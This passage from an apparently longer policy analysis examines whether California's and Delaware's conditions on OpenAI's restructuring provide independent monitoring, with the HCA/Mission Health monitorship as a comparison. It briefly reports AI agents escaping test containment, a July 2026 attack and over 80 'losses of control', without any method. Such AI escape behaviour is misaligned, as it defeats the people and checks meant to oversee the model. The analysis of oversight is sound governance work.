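- access to records and staff;
- regular reports to the authority that made the agreement;
- a fixed term;
- a consequence if the company fails.

Neither Morford nor Galeotti sets a separate rule on access, presumably because a monitor could not do the work without it. Morford says written reports may be appropriate, depending on the case.

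### Three candidates

Three bodies could be said to monitor OpenAI under the conditions. The table applies the tests to each, using the terms of the California Attorney General's memorandum.

| Test | Attorneys general's offices | Safety and Security Committee | Experts under paragraph 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly: separate from OpenAI, but they are the government | No: a committee of the Foundation, and most members also sit on OpenAI Group's board | Partly: separate from OpenAI, but they work for the attorney general |
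| Mandate and work plan | Partly: rights to notice and meetings, but no duty to check anything | Partly: a written mandate on safety, but no published work plan | Partly: a written mandate, but only for transactions that need a 21-day notice |
| Access | Partly: information for meetings and notices, and otherwise only what OpenAI volunteers or a subpoena produces | Partly: company briefings, and the chair can attend board meetings | Partly: information about the transaction |
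| Reports to the authority | No: the offices receive information but owe nobody a report | No: the committee owes the states no reports | Partly: they advise the attorney general on the transaction |
| Fixed term | No: the supervision has no end date | No: the committee is permanent | No: the attorney general decides how long to keep them |
| Consequence | Yes: they can sue | Yes: the committee can halt a release | No: they can only advise |

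None of the three passes every test. The attorneys general have the most legal power, but they have no duty to use it. A monitor under contract has to examine the company and record its findings, whereas Bonta could skip every meeting with OpenAI without violating the memorandum.

The committee knows the most about OpenAI's models and can act fastest, but its own work also needs checking. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, an independent monitor would have asked whether the committee knew how OpenAI was running its hacking tests, and the committee could not credibly answer that question about itself.

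The experts are closest to a conventional monitor because they are outsiders whom the state chooses and the Foundation pays for. However, paragraph 20 covers only their work on transactions.

In principle, the committee could discover a danger, experts could explain it and an attorney general could sue, each making up for the others' weaknesses. But the committee does not have to tell either state what it discovers.

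### Is permanent supervision a substitute?

The conditions arguably provide better oversight than a monitor would. The memorandum has no end date, whereas a monitor leaves when the term ends. OpenAI must be available for at least six meetings a year if its two groups attend separately, compared with the two that Galeotti requires. The memorandum also names a court to settle disputes, and paragraph 20 refers to "the Attorney General's oversight", so the Foundation accepted in writing that some oversight would continue after the deal closed.

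Galeotti's preference for regulators over monitors also supports this argument. If a capable public authority already supervises a company, a monitor adds cost but little else. Bonta and Jennings have subpoena powers that no private monitor has, and they answer to voters.

The weakness of this argument is that supervising charities is very different from supervising AI laboratories. Federal examiners can work inside a large bank for months and routinely read its files. An attorney general's office is mostly lawyers who investigate after something has gone wrong, and the conditions place nobody inside OpenAI. Bonta says OpenAI only "recently" admitted to more than 80 losses of control, although his office had been entitled to quarterly meetings for a year.

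Galeotti also writes that prosecutors may have more reason to appoint a monitor if a company committed crimes while a regulator was supervising it. OpenAI has not been convicted of a crime over the July attack, but the same reasoning applies, because the attack came nine months after the conditions took effect and supervision by two states did not prevent it.

The lack of an end date is only a limited advantage, because a fixed term forces somebody to decide, when it expires, whether the company has solved its problems. Morford recommends letting the government extend the term if the company has not, and end it early if circumstances have changed enough. The memorandum never requires that decision about OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot earn an early release by behaving well.

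"Standing supervision" describes the conditions more accurately than "standing monitorship", because the attorneys general can ask questions indefinitely but no independent party is required to inspect the company.

### A hospital sale with a monitor

State attorneys general have more experience with nonprofit hospitals than with AI companies. When a charity sells its hospitals to a for-profit chain, the attorney general often asks the buyer to keep certain services open for several years, and someone has to check that the buyer does.

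The sale of Mission Health in North Carolina closely resembles OpenAI's restructuring. Mission was a charity that ran a large hospital in Asheville and five smaller ones in the surrounding mountains. HCA Healthcare, a for-profit company, bought it for $1.5 billion in 2019. The money went to a new charity, Dogwood Health Trust, which also gained the right to enforce HCA's promises.

Josh Stein, then North Carolina's attorney general, had no clear power to veto the sale. State law required Mission to give him 30 days' notice and let him take another 30 days to review it. He issued a letter of nonobjection in January 2019 after the parties made several changes, according to the N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026).

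Stein used the review to extend, from 2024 to 2029, HCA's commitments to keep facilities and services open, and he "insisted" on an independent monitor, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care*. The department's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023) records that he also obtained his own right to enforce the commitments. The attorney general can sue on Dogwood's behalf if it fails to act within 40 days of a notice from him.

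Bonta and Jennings had no veto in 2025 either, so the lack of one does not explain why they came away without a monitor.

### What the monitor could see

Dogwood chooses and pays the monitor, but HCA and the attorney general must both consent. The monitor's team must include someone with at least 12 years in hospital management who has never worked for HCA or Mission. Nobody else with a substantial part in the work may have worked for either in the previous five years. These terms come from Affiliated Monitors' *Monitoring Report For Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024). Affiliated Monitors replaced the first monitor, Gibbins Advisors, on 1 April 2024, after Stein approved Dogwood's choice (North Carolina Department of Justice (2024)).

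HCA must report on its own compliance by 30 April each year. The monitor checks that report, requests documents and tours the hospitals with Dogwood. Within 90 days of receiving the report, Dogwood must tell the attorney general if it plans to notify HCA of any potential noncompliance. OpenAI Group has also promised an annual report, but the conditions do not assign anyone to check it.

HCA had considerable control over what information reached the monitor, Affiliated Monitors. Dogwood asked HCA for documents on 5 March 2024 and received its answers on 24 May, seven weeks before the monitor published its report. Each page of the answers had a footer saying the contents were subject to change, and HCA removed the footer when the monitor asked about it. The monitor also gave HCA a list of employees it wanted to interview, but HCA arranged only one interview.

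Access was still difficult two years later. Gerald Coyne, who helps lead the monitoring team, said HCA had withheld some records as privileged or proprietary and had declined to produce others, according to Clifford (2026). HCA's spokesperson said the hospital had provided every document the monitor requested.

The monitor nonetheless found two areas of "potential noncompliance" in July 2026. Federal regulators had warned in October 2025 that Mission might lose its Medicare and Medicaid funding because of threats to patient safety. The hospital had also cut or degraded services, including emergency and cancer care. The monitor recommended going to court over the services unless HCA satisfactorily explained the reductions.

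A finding like this has no immediate effect on HCA. Dogwood evaluates it, the attorney general reviews it, and Dogwood then sends HCA a formal notice, 828newsNOW reported. Dogwood and HCA then discuss the problem. If they cannot agree, the only remedy under the contract is specific performance, according to Dogwood's lawyer, whom Carolina Public Press quotes, so there is no fine for past failures.

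### The lawsuit over "discontinue"

Stein sued HCA in December 2023 for breaking its commitments on emergency and cancer care, and the case has not ended. Before he filed, HCA resisted his investigation. Its lawyers called his demand for information "legally improper and unenforceable" in a letter described in Asheville Watchdog's *HCA lawyers blast AG’s investigative demand as legally improper*. OpenAI's alleged response to Bonta's subpoenas was less confrontational, but in both cases the state needed records from the company to find out whether it had kept its word.

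Much of the lawsuit concerns HCA's promise that it would "not discontinue the provision of" certain services for ten years. The state argues that HCA must keep those services at or above their level before the sale, and that a service can get so poor that it is effectively discontinued. HCA argues that only eliminating a service completely would break the contract, according to WFDD (2026).

Judge Julianna Earp found both readings reasonable. On 27 July 2026 she partly granted and partly denied each side's requests for judgment without a trial, leaving most of the state's claims for trial. No trial date had been set by then, two and a half years after Stein filed the case, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. By late October HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all, which state senator Julie Mayfield called "grasping at straws"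 in North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026).

This is an unpromising precedent for the less specific parts of the OpenAI memorandum, such as the promise about risks to teenagers, which lists no measures. HCA's promise named the services it covered, and lawyers have still spent years arguing over what it means to discontinue one.

The monitor did not fix Mission's problems either. In January 2026 the hospital received its fourth "immediate jeopardy" warning, one of the most serious that federal health regulators issue. But people in Asheville can read an outsider's annual account of which promises HCA appears to have broken, while Californians have nothing similar for OpenAI.

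Dogwood also has the advantage of being separate from HCA. The OpenAI Foundation, like Dogwood, is a charity that can enforce a large company's promises, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation chose the monitor, as Dogwood does, most of the people making the choice would be directors of the company being monitored.

### California's stronger law for hospitals

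California's attorney general has far more power over hospital deals than he had over OpenAI. Under sections 5914 and following of the Corporations Code, a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility must obtain his written consent before it sells the facility or hands over control. He can refuse, or consent with conditions that he can enforce in court. He considers whether the price is fair and how the sale would affect local health care, and the public can comment at a meeting.

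An attorney general's power to set conditions can stop a deal without a lawsuit. In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved the sale of six Catholic hospitals to Prime Healthcare on conditions that included keeping services open for ten years. Prime found the conditions too onerous and withdrew.

The law also lets the attorney general hire experts to monitor compliance with his conditions after a sale and charge the seller or the buyer for them, depending on which has to comply. Paragraph 20 of the OpenAI memorandum seems to be taken from the same law, but it includes only the part about experts who review a transaction. If it had also included the part about monitoring, Bonta could have hired computer scientists to check OpenAI's safety promises at OpenAI's expense. The omission is the best evidence in the text that the two sides did not agree to a monitorship.

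Section 5914 did not cover the restructuring because OpenAI does not run health facilities, so Bonta had to bargain for conditions that he could have imposed on a hospital. California requires most charities that do not run health facilities only to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before they dispose of substantially all their assets, and even that rule was written for charities incorporated in the state.

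California's legislature could extend the consent requirement to other large charities, but applying a new requirement to a deal that closed in 2025 would be much harder.

### Three routes to a real monitor

Amending the memorandum would be the simplest way to add a monitor, because Bonta and the Foundation could agree to it without a judge. OpenAI Group should also sign, since it holds the records a monitor would need. OpenAI does not have to agree, but Bonta's lawsuit and the planned stock-market listing give it reasons to. If the listing requires a 21-day notice, Bonta could ask for a monitor in return for not objecting, much as Stein did in North Carolina.

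The amended memorandum would still only be a contract, which Bonta would have to sue to enforce and a successor could agree to end.

California's lawsuit could produce stronger oversight, because the Attorney General named both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. The two defendants could settle by accepting a court judgment that includes a monitor, and would then risk contempt of court if they refused to cooperate.

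If Bonta won at trial instead, the judge could impose a monitor. California's unfair-competition law allows any order necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, including the appointment of a receiver to take control of a business's property, which is a much stronger measure than a monitor. A defendant who intentionally violates an injunction under this law can owe up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

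A trial could take years, as the HCA case shows, so a settlement is more realistic. Because the lawsuit concerns how OpenAI tests and contains its models, a judge would probably limit a monitor to that subject. An amended memorandum could cover everything else, such as directors' independence and the mission-only rule.

Delaware offers a less direct route. Jennings could sue the Foundation's directors in the Court of Chancery, which has wide discretion over remedies, and ask it to appoint a monitor. The court's order could require the Foundation to use its rights under the Support and Services Agreement to obtain records and staff from the company. But she would first have to prove that the directors had breached their duties. She is more likely to get a monitor by settling the investigation her office has already begun.

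The monitor's usefulness would depend on the details, whichever route the states took. The table adapts the Justice Department's rules to OpenAI and is meant to avoid the problems at Mission.

| Clause | Possible terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The Foundation and OpenAI Group both accept the monitor | The company has made no promises to California under the memorandum |
| Appointment | OpenAI proposes three to five candidates and the attorney general picks one | OpenAI should not have the final choice |
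| Independence | No work for OpenAI in the two years before or after | The hope of a job could soften a report |
| Mandate | Test environments, monitoring of agents, the committee's approval right and the mission-only rule | Nobody independent now checks these |
| Access | Records and interviews within ten business days, with a judge to settle disputes | HCA took 11 weeks to answer a request and arranged one interview |
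| Incidents | The monitor tells both attorneys general about any escape as soon as it learns of one | The conditions do not require incident reports |
| Reports | A full report to both offices every six months and a summary for the public | OpenAI's own annual report need not mention failures |
| Rejected advice | OpenAI explains its reasons to both offices in writing | They could judge whether the refusal was reasonable |
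| Term | Three years, which the attorney general or judge can extend | OpenAI would have a reason to fix problems quickly |
| Cost | OpenAI Group pays, within a budget that the attorney general approves | The charity's money should go to its mission |

The clause on incidents follows Morford's advice that a monitor should usually report misconduct directly to the government if it endangers public safety or involves senior managers. The clause matters more for OpenAI than for a hospital because of timing. Mission's monitor reviews each calendar year in the following spring and reports in July. On that timetable, an account of the July 2026 attack would reach the public in July 2027. By then, OpenAI would probably have released several new models.

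The Foundation could also appoint a monitor voluntarily, without either state's permission, and paragraph 13 gives it a strong claim to the company's help. But it could dismiss the monitor just as easily.

### Expertise, secrecy and cost

Finding a suitable monitor for OpenAI would be hard because few people know how to contain and test the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked for OpenAI or a competitor. If California copied Mission's rule for the senior member of the team, Paul Christiano would have been ineligible even before he joined the Foundation's board, because he worked at OpenAI until 2021. The Justice Department's two-year rule would exclude fewer people. Someone from a rival laboratory would have the right knowledge, but OpenAI could fairly object to sharing its research with them.

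A team could solve part of this problem, with a former prosecutor running the monitorship and writing the reports while engineers examine the test environments. Morford accepts that scientific or technical experts may suit some cases better than lawyers. METR helped investigate the July attack and has relevant skills, but it would have to consider whether monitoring one AI company would discourage others from working with it.

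Confidentiality is a more serious objection here than it was for HCA. A detailed description of how an agent escaped could help criminals or another agent repeat the escape. Once OpenAI lists its shares, an unpublished report on a dangerous model could also move the share price. These are good reasons to keep the full reports confidential and to have the monitor read the most sensitive records at OpenAI's offices, but they don't justify letting OpenAI decide what the monitor reads.

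OpenAI's lawyers would also worry that documents shown to a monitor might reach people suing the company. The agreement could state that sharing a document does not waive legal privilege, but courts do not always enforce such clauses against people who did not sign the agreement. The monitor could avoid much of the problem by relying on test records and interviews with engineers, which are rarely privileged, and not asking for the lawyers' advice.

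The monitor's fees would hardly matter to OpenAI. Even Ashcroft's maximum of $52 million would be about 0.006 percent of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2026. The larger burden would be the time researchers spent answering questions, and any delay to their work. Galeotti tries to limit such burdens by requiring the monitor to estimate the cost of each phase and the government to approve it in advance.

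A monitor would check whether OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee were doing what they had promised. It would not need to approve every test or release. OpenAI would still make those decisions, and the committee could still overrule them.
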